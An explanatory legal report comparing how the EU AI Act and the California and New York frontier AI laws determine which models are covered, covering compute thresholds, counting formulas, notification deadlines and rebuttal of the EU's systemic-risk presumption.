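# Who decides which frontier AI models are covered: regulator designation in the EU and developer self-classification in US states

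## What it means for a frontier model to be covered

Frontier AI laws place safety and transparency duties on the companies that build the most advanced AI models and leave most other AI developers alone. Such a law needs a test for which models it covers and someone to apply that test. The European Union and the US states of California and New York differ on who decides whether a model is covered and who can overrule that decision. In the EU, a developer must report its model to a regulator, the European Commission, which can reject the developer's objections and can also bring a model under the law on its own initiative. In California and New York, the developer decides for itself whether the law applies, and a state that disagrees must investigate and eventually sue.

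A model or developer is covered if a law's special duties for the most advanced models or their developers apply to it. A coverage dispute is a disagreement between a developer and an authority about whether those duties apply. Self-classification means that the developer determines whether it or its model is covered, with no prior decision by an authority.

### What the laws count

All three laws start from training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. During training, a computer adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) over a very large number of small arithmetic steps. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The AI Act's definition, in the European Commission's online text of *Article 3*, includes "any mathematical operation or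 assignment" with such numbers, and the two states also count operations on whole numbers. Engineers use a similar abbreviation for operations per second, a measure of hardware speed that these laws don't use.

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law presumes or declares a model to be covered. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 operations, and California and New York set theirs at 10^26.

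The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind providers but set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, explain why it counts the operations used in training even though the concern is what a model can do. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so a developer that doubles both roughly quadruples it. Compute therefore reflects both the size of the model and the size of its training data in one number, which developers can estimate without much trouble. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capability, so a developer and a regulator can agree on the count and still disagree about how general or capable the model is.

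### Three laws

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Commission's working test is more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, even at 10^24 FLOP. The Act's covered models are a narrower class, general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, consolidated to July 2026, the law presumes such capabilities once training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also place a model in the class by its own decision, which is called designation. Revenue is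 not part of the test. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Wherever it is based, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces its definitions in *California SB 53* (2025). A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It is a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates,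 had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, and only large frontier developers are liable for them.

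Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The earlier bill applied to developers that spent $100 million or more on compute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The amendment replaced that test with California's definitions, so the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million line are now the same in both states. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the law applies to frontier models that developers build, deploy or operate wholly or partly in New York. The duties resemble California's, but developers have 72 hours rather than 15 days to report an incident. New York also requires large frontier developers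 to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law too, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records.

The EU and state tests overlap but do not match. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a language model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and sells access to it in Paris and San Francisco. The EU presumes the model is covered. California and New York do not count the company as a frontier developer, whatever its revenue, because the model falls short of 10^26 FLOP. Now suppose a start-up with $300 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The EU again presumes the model is covered. Both states treat the start-up as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it must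 produce a basic transparency report and incident reports but does not need a framework, and the penalty clauses of both statutes do not apply to it.

The US states deliberately kept coverage narrow. California's legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

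### Four acts of classification

Classifying a model involves measuring its training compute, notifying the authority, and deciding whether the model is covered. Someone must also have the power to review that decision. The laws assign these roles as follows.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Provider | Developer | Developer |
| Telling the authority | Provider, by notifying the Commission within two weeks | Nobody: the law has no filing on coverage as such | Large frontier developer, by disclosure statement |
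| Deciding | Provider in the first instance, under the 10^25 presumption; the Commission if the provider objects or fails to notify, or if the Commission designates | Developer | Developer |
| Reviewing | The Commission, if the provider of a designated model asks for reassessment; the EU courts | State court, if the Attorney General sues | State court, if the Attorney General sues; the new office, over a missing disclosure statement |

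No authority in any of the three jurisdictions measures the compute used in a training run. The developer calculates it first, because it has the hardware records and knows its own plans. According to the preamble to the AI Act, training at this scale takes planning and an advance allocation of computing resources, so a provider can know before it finishes, and usually before it starts, whether it will cross the threshold. The Commission therefore expects an estimate before the main training run begins. Under the state laws, similarly, a frontier developer includes someone who has only started training and intends to use enough compute. The EU and the states differ in what happens after the developer has made its calculation.

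In the EU, *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it. The provider may attach a rebuttal arguing that the model nonetheless presents no systemic risk. California has no equivalent requirement. Large frontier developers publish a framework and send the state summaries of certain risk assessments, so the state can infer that these companies consider themselves covered. But a company that has concluded it is outside the law publishes nothing, and neither does one that never came near the threshold, so the Attorney General's office cannot tell the two apart by what they publish. New York narrows this gap only partly, because its disclosure statements come from companies that already accept that they are large frontier developers.

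A model can be covered in the EU without the regulator designating it, so the usual description of the EU system as regulator designation needs some qualification. The European Commission reads the Act to mean that the duties apply as soon as a model has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above 10^25, and that a provider's rebuttal does not suspend them. Ordinarily, the provider counts its training compute, notifies the Commission and complies. The Commission then need not issue any decision about coverage, and the process is much like self-classification with a duty to report. The Commission's power matters mainly when a provider objects or fails to notify, or when a model below 10^25 seems as capable as those above it.

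The criteria also differ. EU coverage ultimately depends on capability, with compute as evidence, and the result can change because the Commission does not treat "the most advanced models" as a fixed level. State coverage depends on fixed facts: how many operations were used to train the model, how much revenue the developer has, and whether the model is a foundation model. In California or New York, a developer above 10^26 operations cannot avoid coverage by showing that its model is mediocre, and an attorney general cannot bring in a model at 9 × 10^25, however capable it is.

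A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for reassessment after six months, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority over how the Act is interpreted. In the states, usually no one outside the company will rule on coverage until there is a lawsuit, although New York's new office could do so earlier because it can fine a company that should have filed and did not. The Commission's position is that a provider above the threshold must produce the evidence that the presumption does not hold for its model, whereas a state attorney general suing for penalties would ordinarily have to prove, as plaintiff, that the developer was covered, using records that the developer holds.

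### The position in December 2026

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, can now request information, demand access to a model for evaluation, require a provider to mitigate risks, and restrict or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Office says it still prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and keeps the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according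 to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. EU legislators amended the Act in 2026, mainly to delay its rules for high-risk AI systems, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The consolidated text keeps the 10^25 figure.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its new powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties, so the Office must already have had a view of which providers belonged in that group.

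California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 no developer has to file a disclosure statement with New York yet.

### Why either side would contest coverage

The most obvious reason for a developer to avoid coverage is the work and expense it brings. Covered providers in the EU have to run adversarial tests, track incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Those that release their models under a free and open-source licence also lose exemptions from documentation duties. In New York, a large frontier developer must pay a share of the new office's running costs and, if it is privately held, disclose its major owners.

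For the biggest companies, liability is probably a stronger motive to contest coverage than paperwork. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frontier AI frameworks voluntarily, so much of the paperwork is not new to them. But the Attorney General can now seek a penalty against a large frontier developer that fails to follow its own framework. Even so, a company far above every threshold has little to gain from disputing coverage, because it would almost certainly lose. Disputes seem likelier from developers near the thresholds, such as one whose training compute is 1.1 × 10^26 operations by one way of counting and 0.9 × 10^26 by another, or one whose revenue passes $500 million only when an affiliate's sales are included. In the EU, disputes may also come from a developer whose model used a great deal of compute to reach capabilities that rivals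 have since surpassed.

An authority has reason to decide for itself whether a model is covered, because developers can make mistakes or conceal information. A developer may leave part of its training out of the compute count or never notify the authority. Unlike the states, the Commission can also act on a model whose capabilities or impact match the frontier even though its compute does not.

Coverage usually matters to a state attorney general because it determines whether the state can penalize a developer's conduct. Suppose a model contributes to a deadly incident and its developer doesn't report it. The state can penalize that failure only if the model was a frontier model and the developer a large one, and a developer that classified itself as outside the law will dispute that both conditions were met.

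## How each law counts training compute

A developer and an authority with the same records can still disagree about whether a model crossed a threshold, because they may count different operations as training. The Commission has published an annex of counting rules for the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The California and New York statutes address counting for their threshold of 10^26 in a single sentence, worded identically in each.

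The annex is part of the guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025. That version still appears to be current, since the Commission's web page for them, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, shows no revision. The AI Office has since answered common questions about compute thresholds and modified models, according to *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a summary by the digital-policy project CADE. Those answers supplement the guidelines without replacing them. The Commission has said it will review the guidelines when experience or technology makes that necessary.

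### Two formulas

Providers may estimate training compute by any method that is accurate enough. The annex describes two. The first works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of GPUs (the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI training) or other hardware units. L is how long they run, in seconds. H is the peak theoretical performance of one chip, in operations per second. U is utilisation, the average share of that peak that the chips reach, which is well below 100% in practice because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. A provider that mixes types of chip uses an average for H, weighted by the number of each type. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

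Suppose a company runs 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. The Commission puts the chip's peak at 989 trillion operations per second. At 35% utilisation, the company has used 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and is below the EU threshold. At 40%, it has used 1.03 × 10^25 and is above it. The number of chips and the hours can be checked against invoices and job logs, and the manufacturer publishes the peak, so utilisation is probably the figure most likely to be wrong, whether through an honest mistake or a convenient assumption. When the Commission itself applied the formula to two existing models using their published GPU hours, it had to assume a utilisation of 50%.

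The second formula works from the model's architecture:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes during training. A token counts each time the model processes it, so in one of the Commission's examples, a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times has a D of about 10 trillion. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In a forward pass, the model turns its input into a prediction, which takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. In a backward pass, the computer works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. So a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 = 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

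This approximation holds for large dense language models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If such a model uses a tenth of its parameters per token, putting the full number into the formula overstates its compute roughly tenfold. The developer therefore has to use the general rule behind the formula, which multiplies the number of passes by the number of operations in each full pass.

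The two methods can also give different totals for the same project. A developer that multiplies chips by hours will count training steps that were lost in a crash, unless it subtracts them. The architecture formula leaves out those steps, along with everything the developer did outside the training passes, such as generating data.

### What the EU count includes

According to the preamble to the AI Act, cumulative compute includes compute used for activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Pre-training is the long first run on a very large data set, and fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, more carefully chosen one. The European Commission turns this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It applies this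 broad count only to systemic risk. For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which identifies general-purpose models, a provider whose model does not carry systemic risk counts only the compute that directly updates parameters.

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. If the data is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the forward passes that produced it, including those for data it threw away. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. A provider that makes a model by merging or averaging the parameters of existing models, or by starting from the parameters of one, also counts the compute used to train those models.

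The Commission lets providers leave out several other kinds of compute:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may be indistinguishable from other public data
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave)
- research that improves the model only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments in generating synthetic data whose results the provider discards
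- training the parent model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger one
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during later training
- recomputing intermediate results that the chips had dropped to save memory

Some of these distinctions are less firm than they look. A provider that keeps one synthetic sample in a thousand counts the compute used to generate all thousand, while a provider that keeps none can call the work a failed experiment and count nothing. Read literally, the exception for public data would also let a provider exclude the compute used to generate its own synthetic data by publishing that data. The Commission's reason for the exception is that nobody can distinguish such data from other data, which hardly applies to the company that generated it.

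Distillation leaves the largest gap. Suppose a provider uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a parent model and another 5 × 10^24 to train a student. The student's count excludes the parent's training, so it may stay below 10^25 even if the student is nearly as capable as its parent. The provider would still have to add the compute used to generate any private data that the parent produced for the student. If the total remained below 10^25, the Commission would have to rely on its power to designate the student based on its capabilities.

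### The 30% margin

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It allows this margin because precise figures are hard to get, especially before training ends. Providers have to document their method, assumptions and uncertainty.

With a 30 per cent margin of error, a reported figure of 9.0 × 10^24 means the true value could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, on either side of the 10^25 threshold. The same is true of any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25. The Commission nonetheless asks for two significant figures in a notification.

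The margin applies to the estimate and does not move the threshold. Under the Act, the presumption depends on the compute the provider actually used, but the Commission's instructions on when to notify use the estimate. A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 need not notify yet, but it must keep monitoring its compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. A provider that reports 9.0 × 10^24 when it actually used 1.1 × 10^25 may therefore have followed the guidelines on estimation and still have a model that the law presumes to be covered.

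The guidelines do not settle what happens to that provider. Fining a company for a careful estimate within the permitted error would seem harsh, but the Commission would have good grounds to insist on notification once better records showed that the model had passed the threshold. A provider that always picked the lowest defensible utilisation would be in a weaker position, because the margin depends on the provider's best judgement and the provider must record its assumptions.

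### One sentence in California and New York

AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, contain the same rule for counting training compute. The total "shall include computing for the original training run" and any computing the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other significant changes to an earlier foundation model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that scored well.

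Under this sentence, a developer must count the pre-training run and all later training of the model together. If it pre-trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and later uses 10^25 more for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.05 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model. The EU count is also cumulative, since the Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's life. A model can therefore cross the threshold after its release in all three jurisdictions.

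Neither legislature addressed synthetic data, discarded runs, the permitted error or numerical precision. Synthetic data is probably the most important omission, because generating it can take a great deal of compute and both sides would have a reasonable argument about whether that compute counts.

Under the architecture formula, training a dense model with 10^12 parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations. If the developer also used 1.5 × 10^25 operations to generate synthetic data, the total is 1.05 × 10^26. In California and New York, the model is a frontier model only if the data generation counts. In that case, a company with revenue above $500 million and no other large model would have all the duties of a large frontier developer; otherwise it would have none of them. In the EU, the data generation doesn't affect the model's status, because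 the model is already at nine times the threshold without it. The Commission would count it anyway unless the data were public.

Generating text needs only forward passes, which take about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model of the same size could produce 7.5 trillion tokens with 1.5 × 10^25 operations. If the developer kept a tenth of those tokens and only the kept data counted, generation would add 1.5 × 10^24 operations, bringing the total to 9.15 × 10^25, still below the threshold. To show that the model crosses the threshold, a state would have to show that the discarded data counts too. The Commission's guidelines address this point, but the state statutes do not.

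A developer would argue that generating data is not part of a "training run" because it does not change any parameters. It could add that the EU named synthetic data generation in the preamble to the AI Act in 2024, and that California's legislature had that example in 2025 but left it off its own list. The state's lawyers would answer that "shall include" introduces examples, not a complete list, and that the main definition covers any model "trained using" enough computing power. They could also point out that the statutes expressly count computing for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates large amounts of text and much of it is only scored and thrown away. It would be odd to count tokens generated during that stage but not the same tokens generated a month earlier for a data set. The state seems to have the stronger argument about the law's purpose, and the developer about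 the ordinary meaning of "training run", but no court has yet had to decide between them.

Discarded runs raise a similar problem. If a developer trains for three weeks, finds a fault, and starts again from the beginning, "the original training run" most naturally means the new run, because it produced the final model's parameters. The phrase is less clear when the developer goes back only a few days, to a saved copy, and continues from there. The lost days were part of the run in the ordinary sense, but the Commission's general rule would probably exclude their compute because it contributed nothing to the model's capabilities.

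The short wording of the state laws can work against developers. The Commission excludes compute used to train reward models, but a state could try to count it because it is arguably part of the "computing for" reinforcement learning.

Curl (2025) identifies two ambiguities in the definition in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, one of which concerns distillation. Curl, a law student who advises New Mexico's attorney general on technology, warns that a developer could avoid SB 53 by training a large teacher model and distilling it into a smaller one, and he suggests that the state may need to count the teacher's compute. A developer that trained the teacher itself would still be covered if the teacher exceeded the threshold, even if it never released the teacher. But the student would not count as a frontier model, so the developer could release it without a transparency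 report. When another company modifies a model, the Commission generally treats that company as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Curl thinks the state law, by contrast, seems to add the original model's compute to the modifier's total.

The states have no equivalent of the 30% margin. A developer that calculates 9.5 × 10^25 has no official standard for judging whether its method was good enough. Both statutes exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, but only from the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a company's own framework. Neither statute provides such a defence for a company that miscounts, concludes that it is outside the law and publishes nothing. A court might consider an honest mistake when setting the penalty, although New York's statute ties the amount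 to the severity of the violation and does not mention the developer's state of mind.

Numerical precision is the number of bits a computer uses for each number. Chips work faster at low precision, and an H100 has about twice the peak speed with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A developer might want to count an 8-bit operation as half an operation, arguing that it does less work. The Commission rules this out by telling providers to count all operations equally. The state definitions refer to "integer or floating-point operations" without any weighting, so the plain reading is the same, but a developer would have slightly more room to argue. The word "integer" could also make the state count higher than the EU count. Developers sometimes compress a finished model so that it runs on integers (whole numbers). If such a model generates the synthetic data, the state definitions explicitly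 include its integer operations, while the AI Act's definition of a FLOP covers only floating-point operations.

### Who could fill the gaps

California's Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations to the legislature, which would have to amend the law to change the definition, according to the statutory text reproduced in the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Curl overstates this role in writing that the department can update the definition. The department must consider how simple it is to determine coverage and whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer. A rule on synthetic data could make coverage simpler to determine, but it would help less with verification, since outsiders rarely know how much data a developer generated and threw away. The department took public comments until June 2026, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. As of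 August 2026, the state's register of agency reports showed no filing from the department (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

New York can act faster because the New York State Senate's text authorises the new office in the Department of Financial Services to adopt rules that implement the law. How to count compute is an obvious subject for such a rule, and the office could borrow much of the Commission's annex, including the 30% margin. A developer could still challenge a rule that counted discarded synthetic data by arguing that it added something the legislature had left out. California's sentence is identical, so a New York rule might influence how a California court reads its own law, but it would not bind that court.

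## Notifying the Commission and rebutting the presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act covers notification and rebuttal in three short paragraphs of Article 52. Most of the detail comes from the Commission's guidelines, which a provider may dispute in court.

A hypothetical company in Toronto plans to train a dense language model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens and sell access to it in the EU. Under the architecture formula, training will take 6 × 2 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The company approves the budget and reserves the chips on 1 March. Pre-training runs at a steady pace from 1 May to 30 June, so cumulative compute passes 10^25 FLOP on about 26 May. The company plans to release the model on 1 September.

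### When the two weeks begin

Under the European Commission's text of Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". The company has known since 1 March how much compute it will use, so its deadline is probably 15 March, more than six weeks before training starts. If the two weeks ran only from when the model met the requirement, the deadline would be 9 June.

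Recital 112, a paragraph of the Act's preamble, gives the reasons for such an early deadline. (Recitals help courts to interpret an EU law but create no duties themselves.) According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a page from the law firm's guide to the Act, early notice lets the AI Office anticipate new models with systemic risk and lets providers start talking to the Office. The recital adds that notice is especially important for models that providers plan to release as open source, because compliance measures may be harder to apply after release. If the Toronto company published its model's parameters on 1 September, anyone could copy them, and an order to withdraw the model on 2 September would achieve little.

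The European Commission's guidelines set a slightly lower bar for notification than the Act does. The Act refers to what the provider knows, while the guidelines refer to whether the provider can reasonably foresee that it is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. The law firm Quinn Emanuel likewise says the duty arises before training if the provider can reasonably foresee that it will meet the requirement. The difference matters to a company still deciding between training runs of 2.4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP. It does not know that it will cross the threshold, but it may well think it is reasonably likely to.

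The Commission does not specify how long before the large pre-training run a provider must estimate its compute. It would be risky for the Toronto company to put off its estimate until the last week of April and count two weeks from then, because a company that has reserved enough chips for 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP would struggle to claim that it had no idea of the total.

The two-week notification period can also begin after release, so a provider below the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute. Suppose the company had planned a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and had not notified the Commission. In October, after releasing the model, it decides to use another 3 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning, which will bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The two weeks then run from the October decision.

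The company could object that in March there is no model to notify. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This argument seems weak, because it would make the words "it becomes known that it will be met" almost redundant, and because under the recital the AI Office is expected to hear of models before their release. The objection is stronger for a company that trains a large model with no plan to offer it in the EU. The European Commission's FAQ describes the duty as covering models "to be placed on the EU market", so such a company presumably need not notify unless its plans change.

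The Act is less clear about a model that matches the best models but was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Article 52(1) ties the duty to notify to high-impact capabilities, and the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. Read literally, the article requires the provider of such a model to notify too. In another FAQ, the European Commission also writes that providers must notify when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. But for the time being, the guidelines list only two triggers, which are the compute threshold and a large enough modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The Commission could hardly fine a provider for relying on that list, but it could still designate the model. When a provider above the threshold fails to notify, the Commission can both designate the model and fine the provider.

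### What the notification contains

A provider that accepts the classification can submit a short notification. It must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement. For a model above the compute threshold, the European Commission takes this to mean the estimated compute and how the provider estimated it, including any approximations it made where it lacked precise information. The Toronto company would report 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and explain that it multiplied the planned parameters by the planned tokens. It need not describe the model's capabilities unless it wants to contest the classification.

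Providers used to arrange notifications by email with the AI Office, which offered practical guidance, according to an earlier version of the European Commission's web page. According to the current page, they must now use EU SEND, a secure platform for submitting documents. A provider's authorised representative in the EU can submit the notification for it. A Canadian company must generally appoint such a representative before it puts a model on the EU market.

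### What a rebuttal has to prove

Article 52(2) allows the provider to present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, "exceptionally" and "due to its specific characteristics", does not present systemic risks. The European Commission accepts two lines of argument. The provider can argue that the model lacks the high-impact capabilities it is presumed to have, or that it has them but still presents no systemic risk.

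The first line of argument works because the Act defines systemic risks as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without those capabilities cannot present them. The provider must produce the evidence and should include the information it has about the model's achieved or expected capabilities. This can be benchmark results or forecasts of them, for example from a scaling analysis. In a scaling analysis, a developer trains several small versions of a model with increasing amounts of compute, measures how their scores rise, and extends the trend to the full size.

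Suppose the Toronto company's small models score 40% on a difficult benchmark at 10^22 FLOP, 50% at 10^23 and 60% at 10^24. The score rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Going from 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP is a 24-fold increase, or 1.38 tenfold steps, so the company forecasts a score of about 74%. If the best models on the market score 92%, the company has some initial evidence for rebutting the presumption.

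The forecast could easily be too low. Reinforcement learning after pre-training can raise scores well above the trend, as can letting the model run code or search the web. This is presumably why the Commission strongly advises providers to add anything else relevant to capability, including the model's architecture and size, how they select and process data, their training techniques, the tools they expect the model to use, and how much text it can take in at once.

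A provider writing a rebuttal benefits from low scores, whereas companies normally look for the settings in which their models score best. The provider also chooses the benchmarks and runs the tests. The Commission can compare the filing with what the provider tells customers at launch, or evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out procedures for evaluations and fines, allows it to request access for an evaluation to everything the provider's own employees can use, including the model's parameters.

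It is less clear how convincing the evidence must be. Under the guidelines, a provider's arguments must be well supported and must succeed in "manifestly calling into question this presumption". Calling a presumption into question sounds easier than disproving it, although "manifestly" suggests that the doubt must be obvious without a long inquiry. The wording of Article 52 is more demanding, since it expects the provider "to demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risks. If a provider's evidence raised serious doubt but fell short of proof, the provider would rely on the guidelines, but the Commission could cite the Act to reject the arguments. EU courts have already interpreted very similar wording under the Digital Markets Act, a law on large online platforms.

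The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. Other things being equal, a provider at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a better chance of rebutting the presumption than the Toronto company at 2.4 × 10^25. A provider at 2 × 10^26 would need an exceptionally strong explanation for why that much compute had not produced a more capable model.

The Act also leaves some doubt about which models the Commission should use for comparison. The Commission can treat text-to-video models as general-purpose. If one were trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, its provider could argue that, unlike the most advanced language models, it cannot write software or reason through a legal problem. The Commission could answer that it makes video as well as any model in the world. Either comparison fits the Act's wording, which refers to the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose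 models.

### Capable models without systemic risk

The second argument is closer to the wording of Article 52(2), which lets a provider argue that its model presents no systemic risks "although it meets that requirement", meaning the requirement of high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's FAQ allows for a model that does not present systemic risks "for other reasons", and Quinn Emanuel also treats this as a separate ground. None of the three gives an example of a model that would succeed on it.

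*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal paper that compares the AI Act with the EU's platform rules, breaks the Act's definition of systemic risk into three elements. The risk must have a significant impact, be specific to high-impact capabilities, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the products and services that other companies build on the model. To rebut the presumption, a provider must show that every serious risk its model might pose lacks at least one of these elements.

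Under the definition of systemic risk, a model's significant impact on the EU market can come from its reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, basic rights or society at large. A provider that argues its model has little impact because it has only forty business customers addresses only reach. A model with very few users may still have foreseeable effects on public health if it could help one of them design a pathogen.

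A provider might also keep the model inside its own product so that nobody else can build on it. This addresses the spread of risk across the value chain, but it depends on a business decision that the company could quickly reverse. It also looks much like a mitigation, and the European Commission does not accept existing or planned mitigations as grounds for excluding a model. In the Commission's view, a model with mitigations still poses systemic risks, which the provider must continue to assess and reduce. The provider can use the same mitigations to comply with those duties.

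That position conflicts with *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, which treats high-impact capabilities as necessary for coverage but not sufficient. The paper argues that the law would otherwise cover every model among the most advanced, even one that presented no systemic risk because of, for example, "near-perfect guardrails". This argument has some force, since the question under Article 52(2) is whether the model presents systemic risks, and a trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests is arguably one of the model's characteristics. But the Commission has a strong practical answer. If good guardrails exempted a model, the Act would no longer require the provider to test those guardrails, report serious incidents or protect the model from theft, so the exemption would remove the legal reason to maintain the safeguards that justified it.

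This leaves the requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, which the paper reads in three possible ways:

- The type of risk must be specific to the most advanced models. Hardly any type would qualify, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- The level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones.
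- The risk must come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if ordinary models share them, such as producing text.

The paper argues that the third reading is the best policy but concludes that the second fits the law best. The second is also the most useful to a provider, because it would let the provider argue that its model adds little to the dangers older models already create.

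The Toronto company could try this by removing material on biology, chemistry and nuclear physics from its training data. The finished model might match the best models in law, mathematics and programming but be no better than a much older model at helping someone make a pathogen. The company would then argue that the model never acquired the dangerous capability, so there is nothing to mitigate. The Commission could reply that filtering data to make a model safer is itself a mitigation. Its guidelines do not settle the question, because they exclude mitigations but also list data curation among the facts that help to establish what a model can do. The company's position seems stronger here than in the case of guardrails, at least if the missing knowledge is hard to restore, because a user cannot prompt a model to use knowledge it does not have.

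Even then, the company would have dealt with only one kind of risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, specifies four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A model that programs as well as the best in the world is probably also good at finding security flaws, and one that argues law well can probably persuade people. The company can't filter out these abilities without losing much of what makes the model useful, and might then do better to argue that the model no longer has high-impact capabilities at all. The second line of argument may be open in principle, but it is hard to describe a general language model for which it would succeed.

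### The Commission's decision and its effects

The European Commission must accept or reject the arguments and give reasons either way. If it intends to reject them, it first sends the provider a draft decision and lets the provider respond. The provider also has a right to see its file, subject to the protection of other people's confidential information and business secrets. These guarantees come from the right to good administration in Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

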